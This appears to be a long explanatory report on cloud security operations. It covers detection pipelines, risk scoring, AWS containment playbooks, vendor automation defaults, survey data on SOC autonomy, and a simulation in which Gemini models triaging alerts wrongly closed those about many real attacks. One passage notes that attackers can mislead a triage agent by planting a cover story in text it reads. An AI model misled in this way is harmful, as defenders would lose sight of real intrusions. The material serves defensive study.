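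Delivery time adds to these delays, since a rule can't run on a record that hasn't arrived. Wachdorf and Champlin (2026) write in *Measuring and Tracking Detection Latency to Uplevel SecOps* that many products have no built-in way to link the time of an event accurately to the time of its detection. A SOC may therefore not know how slow its own pipeline is.

A rule works only if its author anticipated the attack or something similar. A behaviour baseline requires less foresight because software learns what each person, device or program usually does and flags departures, such as an account reading a dataset for the first time or a service sending far more data than its average. The baseline must account for regular changes in activity, however. In Canale's simulation, nightly backups sent about 30 times the daytime traffic between sites. A baseline that ignored the time of day raised false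 alarms about the backups and found only two of 14 abnormal transfers. A baseline that compared each hour with the same hour on other days found seven.

### Adding up weak signals

Most of what rules and baselines flag is too weak to justify an alert. Elastic has a rule that collects every sign-in Microsoft has marked as risky, and labels it a "building block" that nobody should use alone. At Hugging Face, by Lee's account, the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. To catch an intrusion of this kind, a pipeline can keep a running risk score for each identity, such as a person, device or program, and raise the score with every signal:

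r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here r is the risk so far and w is the weight of the new signal, both between 0 and 1. Each new signal closes a fraction w of the gap between r and 1. Signals of weight 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.79, and the final risk would be the same in any order. Canale's software raises an alert at 0.7 if two different signals support it or one signal weighs at least 0.5, so in this example it would raise the alert at the second signal.

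This way of combining evidence, called a noisy-OR, treats each signal as an independent reason for suspicion, but real signals often share a cause. An engineer making one late-night repair could set off three rules, and the formula would count the repair three times. Canale cautions that his scores rank alerts and are not probabilities, so a risk of 0.79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of an attack.

The weight depends on how often the rule fires. In the version that Canale recommends,

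w = s/(1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires each day. A score of 0.8 counts as 0.73 if the rule fires once a day (0.8 ÷ 1.1), and as 0.07 if it fires a hundred times (0.8 ÷ 11). The rare signal is enough for an alert by itself, whereas it would take about sixteen of the common ones to reach 0.7. This goes some way towards solving Axelsson's problem, because the rules that fire most on harmless activity lose most of their influence. Compared with a milder discount, it cut false alerts in the simulation from 290 to 30 a day while the software found the same share of attacks.

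But the discount gives less weight to any rule that fires often, even if the rule is right. In a company that installs hundreds of new programs a day, a rule that flags never-seen programs gets almost no weight, even on the day when one of them is malicious. An intruder who could trigger a rule repeatedly beforehand might also be able to reduce its weight.

Evidence also counts for less as it ages. Canale halves an identity's risk score every six hours, so a signal of 0.5 counts as 0.25 six hours later. This helps an intruder who works slowly, but a longer half-life produces more false alerts. When he raised it from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from about 10 a day to 120. Calculating the score takes four or five microseconds per event, but if the decisive signal comes from a slow log, the score can't reach the threshold until that log arrives.

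### One person, several logs

The formula helps only if the software can link related signals. Suppose the signal of 0.5 came from an engineer's laptop that ran an unknown program, the 0.4 from a credential issued in a city where she has never worked, and the 0.3 from a container that read a file of passwords. One log names the laptop, another the credential and the third the container. If the software scores them separately, none reaches 0.7 and it doesn't report the attack. If its records show that the laptop and credential are hers and that she started the container, it can combine the three signals into a single score of 0.79 for her.

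The evidence of the Hugging Face intrusion was similarly scattered. Elastic lists where each part of such an attack would appear. A sensor on the first machine could record a program reading a credential. The audit log of Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, could show somebody using that credential to list secrets, and AWS's log could show a cloud key in use from a new network. Elastic advises SOCs to combine these sources. It compiled the list from public accounts after the intrusion, to promote its rules, so the list is better evidence of where to look than of what Elastic's product would have caught.

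Software can also follow looser links. Canale's software passes 40% of a signal's weight to anything else that appears in the same events. It exempts anything with more than 150 such connections, because a service that everybody uses would otherwise spread suspicion across the whole company. When Canale removed the links but kept the signals, the software found 62% of the attacks that crossed several systems, down from 81% at the same limit on false alerts.

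Linking can take longer than any other stage. Google Cloud gives the example of an event at 1:00 pm that contains only a network address. At 2:30 pm another log shows which workstation had that address, so the software updates the earlier event and later runs its rules again. An alert that depends on the workstation's name would come at least 90 minutes after the event. Google's graph, which links known signs of attack to a company's assets, can take 30 hours or several days to update.

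### What a language model adds

Only a small fraction of events reaches a language model. In Canale's simulation, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals, which the software combined into 85 alerts for the model. With each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and facts about the people involved, such as their role, usual hours and whether they were on call. It returned a verdict of malicious, benign or needing review, with a confidence score and a list of the events it had relied on. In the basic version, a benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert without an analyst seeing it.

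An agent can also decide what to look up. For the retailer's alert, one innocent explanation is that an engineer was repairing an outage at two in the morning. If so, there should be a report of the outage, the engineer should probably be on the on-call schedule, and the new account should have gone on to do repair work. The agent can search for this evidence and, if it finds none, reject the explanation in its verdict. It cannot look up what nobody has written down. An attacker can also mislead it by putting a plausible cover story in text it reads, such as the reason given for a request.

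Canale found that a small Google Gemini model took 0.9 seconds and cost $0.0008 per alert, while a larger one took 6.1 seconds and cost $0.009. The 85 alerts a day cost 7 cents with the small model and 76 cents with the large one. At the same prices, sending every event from a company of 200 people to a model would cost about $340 a day with the small one or $3,800 with the large one, so the cheap stages come first. Over two simulated days, an agent that looked up its own evidence cost $2.91, compared with $1.99 for the same model with prepared evidence. Elastic claims that agents cut triage time in its SOC from 30 minutes to under three.

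Six seconds is about 2% of the average wait for an AWS log record, so a faster model would be of little help to a SOC that depends on those logs. It could help more when the evidence comes straight from a sensor.

### Blocking an action or reacting to it

A detector that reads logs can only react to something that has already happened. An in-line check is in the request's path and allows or refuses an action before it completes. The control plane's permission check works this way. Canale's simulated company has several others. A proxy checks the user and the state of their device before letting a request through to an internal application. Before a program starts in production, another check confirms that it came from reviewed source code. The operating system refuses some system calls from containers, such as those that load new code into the kernel.

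According to Microsoft, some of its detections run during a sign-in, so if the sign-in looks risky, a policy can block the intruder before they get into the account. The details appear in analysts' reports five to ten minutes later. Other detections require slower analysis and take up to 48 hours to appear, during which an intruder who got in can use the account.

An in-line check has to be quick, because a person or program is waiting for the answer. Canale's design allows 50 milliseconds to score a new program, and his software met that limit for more than 99% of files at moderate loads. A language model that paused every request for six seconds would make most services unusable. The check also has to decide using only the evidence available at that moment. When the engineer's laptop runs the unknown program, the other two signals do not exist yet, so the only evidence is a signal with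 a weight of 0.5, which is a weak reason to interrupt her work.

In-line blocking therefore suits actions that are almost never legitimate, while reacting later suits attacks that become recognisable only over several steps. Some checks can do either. The source code check, for example, has a trial mode that records a violation but lets the program start, so it serves only as another source of signals. Whether software can block an action also depends on where it runs. Elastic's preventive rules cover programs on a machine, where its sensor can intervene. Its rules for Kubernetes and AWS logs only detect, because the provider has already handled a request by the time it appears in the log.

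In the Amazon case, a permission rule that barred the function from creating keys for administrators would have stopped the intruder in the eighth minute without any detector. But someone would have had to write it before the attack, for a function that probably attracted little attention. Defenders need less foresight if they use software that reacts to the log, but the intruder may have had the key for five minutes by the time the record arrives.

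## How does software contain an intrusion in the cloud?

To stop an intruder, another program has to receive the alert, choose a response, request the change from the control plane and check that the intruder has lost access. AWS publishes instructions for each step, and the case of the key stolen from the retailer illustrates how the steps work together.

### From the finding to the disabled key

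Suppose the retailer uses GuardDuty, AWS's detection service, which reports each suspected attack as a "finding" that lists the account, the kind of activity and a severity score. According to AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge*, GuardDuty publishes findings to a channel that passes messages between programs. The retailer writes a rule to select the findings that software should act on. AWS's sample rule selects those with a severity from 4 to 10, meaning medium, high and critical. When a finding matches the rule, the channel sends it to a function, which then runs.

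GuardDuty sends new findings in near real time, or within five minutes according to AWS's help forum. But it groups later occurrences of the same finding and sends them every six hours, unless an administrator shortens the interval to one hour or 15 minutes. If the retailer's function crashes on the first notice at 2 a.m., the next might not come until 8 a.m. Findings that the retailer has told GuardDuty to suppress as harmless never reach the function, so a rule written to reduce alerts also turns off automatic containment for the findings it covers.

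The function decides what to do. It might check that the key isn't on a list of credentials that only a person may disable, and then start a playbook. AWS offers a ready-made one for a compromised user or role. This playbook first saves the user's configuration so that somebody can restore it later. Then it disables the user's active keys, removes the password for the web console and attaches a policy that denies requests from existing sessions. Finally, it reports each change and any failure. By default it only performs a trial run, so a SOC that forgot to change this setting would receive a report, but the stranger would still have access.

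The playbook itself needs powerful permissions, including the right to create access keys and rewrite policies. AWS warns that the playbook's operations could lead to privilege escalation, in which someone gains more rights than they should have. A containment function with these permissions would have been as useful to the Amazon intruder as the function he hijacked, so a SOC has to guard it as carefully as an administrator's account.

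### Sessions that outlive the key

Disabling a key stops only requests signed with that key. A thief who has already used it to take on a role holds a separate, temporary credential for that session. Netskope, a security vendor, says this credential can keep working after the victim revokes the original key. Role sessions last an hour by default and up to 12 hours, according to AWS, and some other temporary credentials last up to 36 hours. The Amazon intruder opened 14 role sessions, and disabling every key he held would not have ended any of them.

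Temporary credentials stay valid until they expire. However, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains, the control plane checks the permissions behind them at every request. A defender can therefore leave the credential alone and deny what it asks for. Each temporary credential carries the time at which AWS issued it, so a policy can deny every request that meets this condition:

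time of issue < cutoff

With a cutoff of 02:10, a session that the stranger opened at 02:05 fails at its next request, while an employee who signs in again at 02:15 can work normally. The denial affects everyone who was using the role, and AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that they may lose unsaved work. The denial doesn't block requests signed with a long-term key, which have no issue time, or prevent anyone from opening a new session after the cutoff. A playbook therefore has to disable the key as well, or the stranger could use it to assume the role again.

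Neither change takes effect everywhere at once. AWS keeps user and permission data in data centres around the world, and a change made in one takes time to reach the others. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before they depend on it. To allow for the delay, AWS's button for revoking sessions sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, which covers sessions opened before the denial reaches a given region. But AWS also says policy updates may take a few minutes. If the change disabling the key took a minute to reach some region, the intruder might use the key there to open a session after the cutoff. A cautious playbook would wait, check that the key no longer works and revoke sessions again, which moves the cutoff forward.

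The function cannot easily confirm that containment worked. It can read back the key's status and the new policy, but this shows only that the control plane accepted the changes. Refused requests from the intruder would be better evidence, but they take about five minutes on average to appear in the customer's log, and there will be none if he has stopped trying. If the notice takes the full five minutes and the permission change takes three more to spread, containment takes eight minutes from the finding, which is how long the Amazon intruder took to become an administrator.

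A role often serves many people or programs, so the SOC may prefer to deny a single session. It can identify the session by name, but the name can change when an intruder moves from one role to another. A "source identity", which a company can require when someone first assumes a role, stays the same across these moves. An explicit denial is also safer than removing the user's permissions, because a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the user access. AWS notes that this access remains unless it is explicitly denied.

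None of these policies works on the root user, the identity that owns the whole AWS account, because nobody can change its permissions. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), by the security vendor Truffle Security, reports that about one in six of the working leaked AWS keys the company had found in public code, datasets and other sources were root keys (10,625 of 64,024).

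### Isolating a container

Now suppose that the retailer's web server, which runs in a container, starts a command shell. GuardDuty's finding includes the identifier of the pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together. The function looks up which machine the pod runs on, then asks Kubernetes to apply a network policy that denies all traffic to and from the pod, as AWS's *Incident response and forensics* recommends.

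The sample policy in that guide applies to every pod labelled as part of the web application. If the retailer runs 20 copies of its web server under one label, the policy would cut off all 20 and take the shop offline. A function can avoid this by giving the suspect pod its own label. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* uses a quarantine label in this way to hold one pod in place while Kubernetes moves the others to different machines.

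The policy might also have no effect. According to Wiz's *Kubernetes incident response*, it works only if the cluster's networking software supports it, and pods that share the host machine's network bypass it. AWS adds that it may fail if the intruder has taken over the machine running the pod. Kubernetes could still accept the policy in each case, so the function needs to test whether traffic still gets through.

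If it does, the function can isolate the whole machine, along with every container on it. AWS's playbook for this saves the machine's firewall settings, briefly replaces them with a set that admits all incoming traffic, and then applies a set that blocks it. The intermediate step is probably meant to break connections that were already open, since tightening a firewall directly can leave them running. Google Cloud breaks existing outside connections by removing the machine's public address.

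Isolating the container does not stop the intruder from using a credential already copied out of it. If the pod had a role that let it read the retailer's stored files, the function must also cut off that role's permissions. Other pods may be using the same role, and AWS tells responders to evaluate whether they can do this without affecting other workloads. A program can make that evaluation only if it can find out which workloads use the role.

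### Saving the evidence

Deleting the container and starting a fresh copy would be simpler, but it would destroy the contents of its memory. Memory can hold malicious code that the intruder never wrote to disk, as well as passwords and details of open connections. A disk snapshot does not capture these, and without them investigators may be unable to work out how the intruder got in or which credentials to replace.

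AWS's container guide puts isolation first. Responders then copy the machine's memory, record its running programs and open ports, save the state of each container and take a snapshot of the disks. A post on AWS's security blog describes isolating only after the evidence is saved. The guide's order seems better against a fast intruder, because blocking the network leaves memory intact. Killing a process does not preserve its memory, so responders who want that evidence have to copy it first, which gives the intruder more time to act.

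Deleting a workload destroys evidence, but Google Cloud says it can make sense when stopping the attack immediately matters more than forensic analysis or keeping the application running. It also advises responders to consider whether an intruder who notices them might start deleting data.

Routine automation can destroy evidence. Google's software replaces machines that seem unhealthy, possibly before the investigation ends, so Google Cloud tells responders to remove the machine from its managed group before they block its network. Kubernetes causes a different problem because it usually replaces a deleted pod with another from the same image, with the same flaw. AWS advises fixing the flaw and starting the replacement before deleting the old pod.

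### The actions compared

Providers publish few timings for these actions. The figure for killing a process is a claim in Palo Alto Networks' *Why the Future of Cloud Security Is Agentic* (2026), which promotes the company's own product and gives no measurements.

| Action | What it stops | What it may break | How soon it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | One running program | The service it provided, and the evidence in its memory | Milliseconds, as Palo Alto Networks claims | Restart the program, without its old memory |
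| Isolate a machine or container | Traffic to and from it | Every service that runs on it | When the new network rules apply; open connections may last longer | Restore the saved rules |
| Disable a key | Requests signed with that key | Every program that uses it | When the change has spread, possibly after minutes | Reactivate it, though AWS strongly advises issuing a new one |
| Revoke sessions | All of a role's sessions from before the cutoff | The work of everybody using the role | About 30 seconds, possibly minutes | Legitimate users sign in again |
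| Attach a denying policy | The actions it lists, or all actions | Any program that needs those actions | Up to a few minutes | Detach the policy |
| Block a network route | Connections to or from chosen addresses | Legitimate traffic on the same route | At once for new connections; open ones may continue | Delete the rule |
| Revert a configuration | Use of the changed setting | Whatever had come to rely on the change | Depends on the setting; up to a few minutes for permissions | Make the change again |

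Undoing a containment action can let the intruder back in. If the SOC removes the denial from a role before the old sessions expire, any session the intruder still holds will work again. AWS's playbook for storage restores the access settings from before containment, so files that were open to the public by mistake would be open again. Restoring can also fail halfway, and AWS's playbooks then give instructions for finishing it by hand.

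### Quarantine without disabling the key

AWS contains some leaked keys itself, before the customer responds. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) describes how AWS scans public code on GitHub and automatically attaches a policy that restricts what the user whose key it finds can do. The key stays active because disabling it would stop any production system that uses it.

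AWS last edited the current policy, the third version, on 16 March 2026. It denies about a hundred kinds of action, such as creating users and keys, starting machines, changing a function's code and running AI models. AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges, "while not impacting the existing resources". If the retailer's programmer had published his key on GitHub and AWS had found it in time, the stranger could not have used it to create an administrator, but the shop's checkout might have kept working with the same key.

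That would depend on what the checkout does. The policy also denies reading stored files and writing log entries, which many legitimate programs do routinely, so a shop that used the key to fetch its product pictures could no longer fetch them. The quarantined user can't disable or delete its own key either, which keeps an intruder from interfering with the keys but means the owner has to use another account to replace them.

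The user can still do anything they had permission to do before, unless the policy lists it. In the Amazon intrusion, the current version would have blocked the changes to the function's code, but not the attempts to take on other roles. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports cloud economist Corey Quinn's criticism that the policy leaves far too much available, including other roles and control over the audit log. AWS has extended the list over time, and according to Clark, it added about 29 actions in October 2024.

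Partial containment gives the owner time to replace the key, but some owners never do, and without a deadline the quarantine can become permanent. When Truffle Security retested leaked keys in August 2026, it found the quarantine policy on 929 of the 7,590 user keys that still worked. Of these, 112 had the original version of the policy, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so they had been in quarantine for about three years or more. The true number of quarantined keys may be higher than 929, because most users' permissions prevented the company from reading their policies. The count also excludes keys that owners had disabled, so it can't be used to estimate what share of owners ignore the warning.

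### Playbooks and agents

AWS's playbook for credentials follows decision rules written in advance. It treats a user differently from a role, and a trial run differently from a real one. Given the same input and account settings, it requests the same changes every time, so a SOC can test it before an attack and know what it will do at any hour. It will also disable the retailer's key even if the checkout depends on it, unless someone has added a check for that.

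An agent could look up where the key had been used, find that the checkout was using it, and choose a policy that blocks new users and machines but leaves the checkout running. In another case it might disable the key outright. Palo Alto Networks argues that playbooks give only an illusion of speed, because a person has to take over as soon as an attack falls outside the playbook's logic. The company sells agents, but the limitation is real, because no playbook author can foresee every combination of credential, service and attack.

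Because of this flexibility, the SOC can't know beforehand which action the agent will choose. The agent might misread the logs and attribute the checkout's requests to the stranger. Palo Alto Networks says that agents need "deterministic guardrails" and should follow validated procedures, and that customers can require an analyst's approval for actions they select. Such an agent selects a playbook and fills in the details. The worst it can do then depends mostly on the playbooks and permissions it has been given, so a SOC could let it quarantine any key but disable only those on an approved list.

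Choosing a response need not delay containment much, since Canale's models took a few seconds per alert and a permission change may take far longer to take effect throughout the cloud.

### Correcting a configuration

Some software changes cloud settings automatically without having detected any intruder. A company might forbid public access to its stored files, for example, and have a program close any that are open. AWS offers playbooks for such corrections, including one that detaches a chosen policy from the users or roles that have it. Palo Alto Networks promises an agent that immediately reverts "configuration drift", meaning settings that no longer match what the customer intended.

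Containment depends on a judgement about behaviour, such as whether the person using a key is its owner. A configuration check is usually more certain, because the program can read directly whether files are public. But the check may not show why a setting was chosen. Public files could belong to the company's website, or an engineer could have opened a network route an hour earlier to end an outage, and closing it would bring the outage back. Configuration problems are also often less urgent, since a setting that has been wrong for months may not need correcting within seconds.

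Correcting the setting doesn't remove an intruder who has already exploited it. If a program had closed the public storage a minute after the Amazon intruder copied his first keys, those keys would still have worked.

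## How much do security teams let software do without approval?

When a security team buys containment software, the vendor's default settings often determine whether anyone has to approve an action first. AWS's playbook for a stolen credential, for example, starts in trial mode. By contrast, automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender that contains attacks in progress, acts without approval on everything the customer has not exempted.

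### Containment that is on by default

Attack disruption combines signals from machines, accounts, email and online applications into one incident, identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls, and cuts them off. According to Microsoft, it can block a device's traffic, disable an account, or keep an account away from protected machines without disabling it elsewhere. Disabling accounts is generally available for Microsoft's own directories. For AWS and for Okta, a company that manages logins, the feature is still in preview (available before general release), and customers must first connect Sentinel to those services. The retailer could therefore have used attack disruption against its AWS intruder only as a preview feature.

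Administrators can exempt particular users, device groups and network address ranges from automated responses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. A customer who wants to turn off automatic containment entirely must open a support case and explain why, and will then receive only alerts.

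Microsoft notes that attack disruption acts without approval even on groups of devices that administrators have put on "Semi" automation, a setting that makes some or all remediation steps wait for a person's approval. Only the setting "no automated response" exempts a group, and it also turns off automatic investigation for those devices. An administrator could easily assume that "Semi" requires approval for attack disruption too, and discover the mistake during an attack.

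An analyst can reverse an action by finding it in Defender's history and choosing "Undo", which releases the device or account. Other software can also reverse an action by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly checks that every current employee's account is enabled, which might reactivate an account that attack disruption has just disabled.

In November 2026 Microsoft added vulnerability shielding, which limits access to a system with a known flaw until somebody installs the fix. Microsoft's *defender news* (2026) describes two ways of using it. Before an attack, an agent proposes a shield and simulates its effect against 90 days of recorded activity, and a person must approve it. During an attack, the software applies shields by itself, trying to block the attacker's route while leaving the usual connections open. Customers can exempt devices and applications,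 remove a shield with one click or turn the feature off. The feature is in preview but on by default, so customers who have never looked at the settings may be testing it on working systems.

### Agents that judge alerts

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent works under tighter limits. It does nothing until an administrator sets it up, chooses which alerts it may handle and gives it an identity with its own permissions. Microsoft says the agent closes alerts it classifies as false and leaves confirmed attacks open for an analyst. It is generally available for emails that employees report as suspicious, and in preview for identity alerts and cloud alerts (mostly about containers).

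The agent can close alerts without approval, but it takes no containment actions, so it can't wrongly cut off anyone's access. If it closes an alert about a real intrusion, the intruder carries on and no analyst has a reason to investigate. An analyst who notices the mistake can change the verdict, and an administrator can pause or remove the agent. So far, the agent can learn from corrections only for email alerts.

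Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* describes a deliberate division of work. Fixed controls stop attacks that the software recognises with high confidence, while agents gather evidence and investigate under human supervision. The division is less clear in vulnerability shielding, where Microsoft says AI reasons about the customer's systems to choose the narrowest effective protection.

In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks announced that three agents were coming to Cortex Cloud, its cloud security product. One would kill malicious processes, another would revert configuration drift, and the third would write fixes for flaws in programs and submit them to developers, who would still have to accept them. Customers decide which actions an agent may take without approval, but the announcement doesn't give the default settings, so it is unclear how much the agents could do alone if a customer changed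 nothing.

| Product | Status in late 2026 | Default | What it does without approval | How customers limit it | How to reverse an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft attack disruption | General release; AWS and Okta accounts in preview | On | Contains devices and disables accounts | Exempt users, device groups or addresses | Choose "Undo" in the action history |
| Microsoft vulnerability shielding | Preview | On | Restricts access to flawed systems during an attack | Exempt devices or applications, or turn it off | Remove the shield with one click |
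| Microsoft triage agent | General release for reported emails; cloud and identity alerts in preview | Off until set up | Closes alerts it judges false | Choose alert types, or pause it | Change the verdict |
| Palo Alto Networks' cloud agents | Announced in February 2026 | Not given | Actions the customer has allowed | Require approval for chosen actions | Not given |

An announced agent may take a long time to reach customers. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* describes a cloud vendor, apparently Google, that announced nine kinds of security agent in April 2025, including ones for response and threat hunting. In August 2026, the vendor's trial documentation listed only one agent, which handled triage and investigation and was limited to five automatic runs an hour. At 120 runs a day, it could automatically examine less than a quarter of the alerts in a SOC that received 500 daily. Vectra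 AI also sells security software, but it acknowledges that other agents were in preview outside the trial.

### The sellers' speed claims

In November 2025 Microsoft said that attack disruption stopped ransomware in an average of three minutes. A year later it gave an average of 30 seconds and said it was disrupting about 68,000 attacks a month. If both averages measure the same thing, the software became six times faster in a year. But Microsoft gives no method or outside check with either figure, so it isn't clear whether the time is measured from the intruder's first access or from when Defender recognises the attack. If an attack went unnoticed for an hour and was stopped 30 seconds after its discovery, the time to disrupt it could be recorded as 30 seconds or as about an hour.

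Also, the figure is for ransomware, much of which runs on machines where Defender can have a sensor. It would be hard to achieve against a thief with an AWS key if the software had to wait for CloudTrail's records.

Microsoft's claims about accuracy vary too. Its documentation promises "99% or higher" confidence for containment, which it explains as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real. *The agentic SOC* puts the confidence at 99.99%. Both can be true, but if the 68,000 monthly disruptions include the mistaken ones, a 1% error rate would mean 680 mistakes a month, and a 0.01% rate would mean about seven. Microsoft itself decides which detections were right, using software and expert review. Before it lets new detectors contain anything, it tests them in a mode that takes no action.

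Palo Alto Networks claimed that an agent it had yet to deliver would kill a process in milliseconds. VentureBeat reports that AI triage decisions in some security operations centers match those of human experts more than 98% of the time and save over 40 hours of work a week, but the article doesn't name the product or the source.

Customers report smaller gains. In a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 72% of those using AI said it had shortened investigations by at least a quarter, and the average reduction was about a third. These are the respondents' own estimates, and the survey's publisher sells such software.

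### What customers permit

That publisher is Prophet Security, which commissioned the research firm ViB to carry out the survey. Vectra AI cites it as evidence that practice lags behind the marketing: 57% of teams using AI in the SOC require a person to review every verdict, and "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions". The original wording gives a somewhat different picture. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports these answers about what AI may do:

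| What the team allows | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommending actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carrying out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Carrying out medium-risk actions as well | 13% |

The last two groups both let AI carry out low-risk actions, so 43% of respondents allow this, not 30%. No respondent allows full autonomy without supervision.

The percentages cover only the 40% of respondents who already use AI in their SOC, or about 100 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points. The 57% who review every verdict do so "before closure", so they check decisions to dismiss an alert as well as decisions to act on one. Such a team couldn't let Microsoft's triage agent close alerts unchecked.

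Even the 40% is uncertain, because "AI in the SOC" can mean anything from a chatbot that summarises logs to an agent that investigates alone. According to Vectra AI, the market research firm Gartner estimated in June 2026 that AI SOC agents had reached 1% to 5% of their potential market. Many of the survey's AI users may therefore have been using something simpler than an agent, unless the survey attracted unusually keen adopters.

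Darktrace, another vendor, ran a larger survey of more than 1,500 people in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In it, 14% of respondents said AI could act independently in their SOC, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% said it could act with a person's approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations. These percentages cover all respondents, whether or not they used AI. On the same basis, Prophet Security's 43% is about 17% of its whole sample (0.43 × 0.40), three points above Darktrace's 14%, although the two surveys may define AI differently.

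In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their tools act independently, but only 9% of threat analysts did. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their tools are, which is plausible because analysts see every day what the software does.

In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 78% of the 536 practitioners surveyed used AI for security. Only 7% of those users described their deployment as "fully autonomous", defined as operating with very little oversight, while 54% were still experimenting or had deployed AI without depending on it. The survey isn't entirely independent of vendors, because Bromiley works for Prophet Security and another security vendor sponsored the report.

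All three surveys may miss containment that people do not think of as AI. A team whose Defender software disables accounts by default could truthfully answer that its AI only makes recommendations, if it thought the question was about chatbots and agents. If the figure of 68,000 attacks a month is roughly right, much containment already happens without approval, some of it probably at companies that would call themselves cautious.

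### Why teams hold back

Some of the gap between products and practice exists because the products are new, and customers can't give much freedom to an agent that is still in preview. Many SOCs also have no settled way of using the tools they own. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that in a separate SANS survey, 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. A SOC without such a workflow may not have decided which actions the software is allowed to take.

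Many respondents also want the software to explain its conclusions better. In Darktrace's survey, 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until explanations improved, and 92% said they needed to understand how a tool makes decisions before they could trust it. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the AI's reasoning. They may have meant that they can read the explanation but can't tell whether it is correct. For example, the software could explain clearly why the retailer's programmer looks like a thief when he is actually repairing an outage.

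Past errors are another reason to require approval. About two thirds of the practitioners in the SANS survey said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. In Prophet Security's survey, 66% of AI users said that the software's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's less than 90% of the time. If the software disagrees with a good analyst on one alert in ten, a SOC with 100 alerts a day gets ten disputed verdicts, and it can find them only by checking. The analyst won't always be right, but few teams would let software disable accounts with that much disagreement.

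A team could let software take a few harmless actions at first and allow more as it proved reliable. But Bromiley found that only 17% of practitioners formally tracked their AI's false-positive rate and 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught, while 45% measured the time and money saved. A team that measures only savings has no evidence of whether the software is ready to act alone.

Trust also depends on the task. When asked which AI decisions they trusted without human involvement, 49% of the practitioners chose classifying threats, 37% incident response and 30% confirming that a threat was real. Oddly, more people trusted AI to respond to an attack than to confirm that there was one. Respondents may have assumed that an analyst had already confirmed the attack, which would be consistent with keeping a person at the triage stage.

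Some stated objections are not about autonomy. Kohgadai's respondents named data privacy and the training of language models on their data most often (44%), followed by poor explanations (41%), cost (36%), difficulty connecting the AI to existing tools (35%) and accuracy (32%). Privacy and cost are equally reasons not to buy a product that only makes recommendations.

The possible damage from an action also seems to matter, although it isn't on that list. Far more teams let software take low-risk actions alone than medium-risk ones. VentureBeat describes a common arrangement in which agents triage alerts by themselves but people approve containment when severity is high. It recommends starting with work where mistakes are recoverable, such as sorting reported emails, and comparing the software's decisions with people's for 30 days. Microsoft bases the decision on the software's confidence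 instead, and lets it act alone even against ransomware, which is about as severe as an alert can be. Under the arrangement VentureBeat describes, a person would have to approve containment of the same attack, even if the software was certain.

In Prophet Security's survey, the median alert waited 23 minutes for an analyst and took about 45 minutes to investigate. Cutting the investigation by a third would bring the total to 53 minutes, still longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. Even if the alert came at the moment of first access and the software finished investigating before the analyst opened it, she would have six minutes to check the verdict and contain the intruder before the average breakout time.

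## How often is the software's judgement right?

The analyst with six minutes left could act at once if she knew that the software's verdict was almost always right. She would need to know what share of real attacks the software dismisses and how many of its containment actions affect legitimate users. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if one alert in a hundred is a real attack, software that dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time and misses every attack. The 98% agreement with human experts that VentureBeat reports therefore doesn't show whether the product is excellent or useless.

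Canale could count both in his simulated company because he planted the attacks and labelled every event in them. Models that judged alerts freely did poorly, and a model restrained by a fixed policy did considerably better.

### Attacks that the models dismissed

The 26 types of attack in the simulation include an insider abusing emergency access and a thief copying user data. Canale also simulated innocent activity that looks much the same, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage.

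To test the language models, he ran the company for two days and scored the last day and a half, in which 73 attacks began. The detectors and risk scores raised 114 alerts in that period, 49 of them false. The true alerts covered 39 of the attacks, so the other 34 were out of reach of any model. Two of Google's Gemini models then judged the alerts in several arrangements:

| Who judged the alerts | False alerts reaching analysts per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
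|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (the small model) | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Flash-lite, with limits on what it could close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 (the larger model) | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe signals going straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that looked up its own evidence | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

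Both models closed about 90% of the false alerts when they judged every alert on prepared evidence. But of the 59 alerts that showed them part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. Analysts can still learn of an attack if other alerts about it stay open, but flash-lite closed every alert about 17 attacks and Gemini 4 did so for 12. Of all attacks, including those the detectors missed, analysts learned of 30% with flash-lite and 37% with Gemini 4, compared with 53% with no model.

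Every event the models cited as evidence existed, and when an alert concerned a real attack, most of the cited events belonged to it. The models' errors could also be consistent. In one repeated run, all 169 verdicts, including those on alerts from the unscored first half-day, matched the originals, so running the same model again would not have caught any of them.

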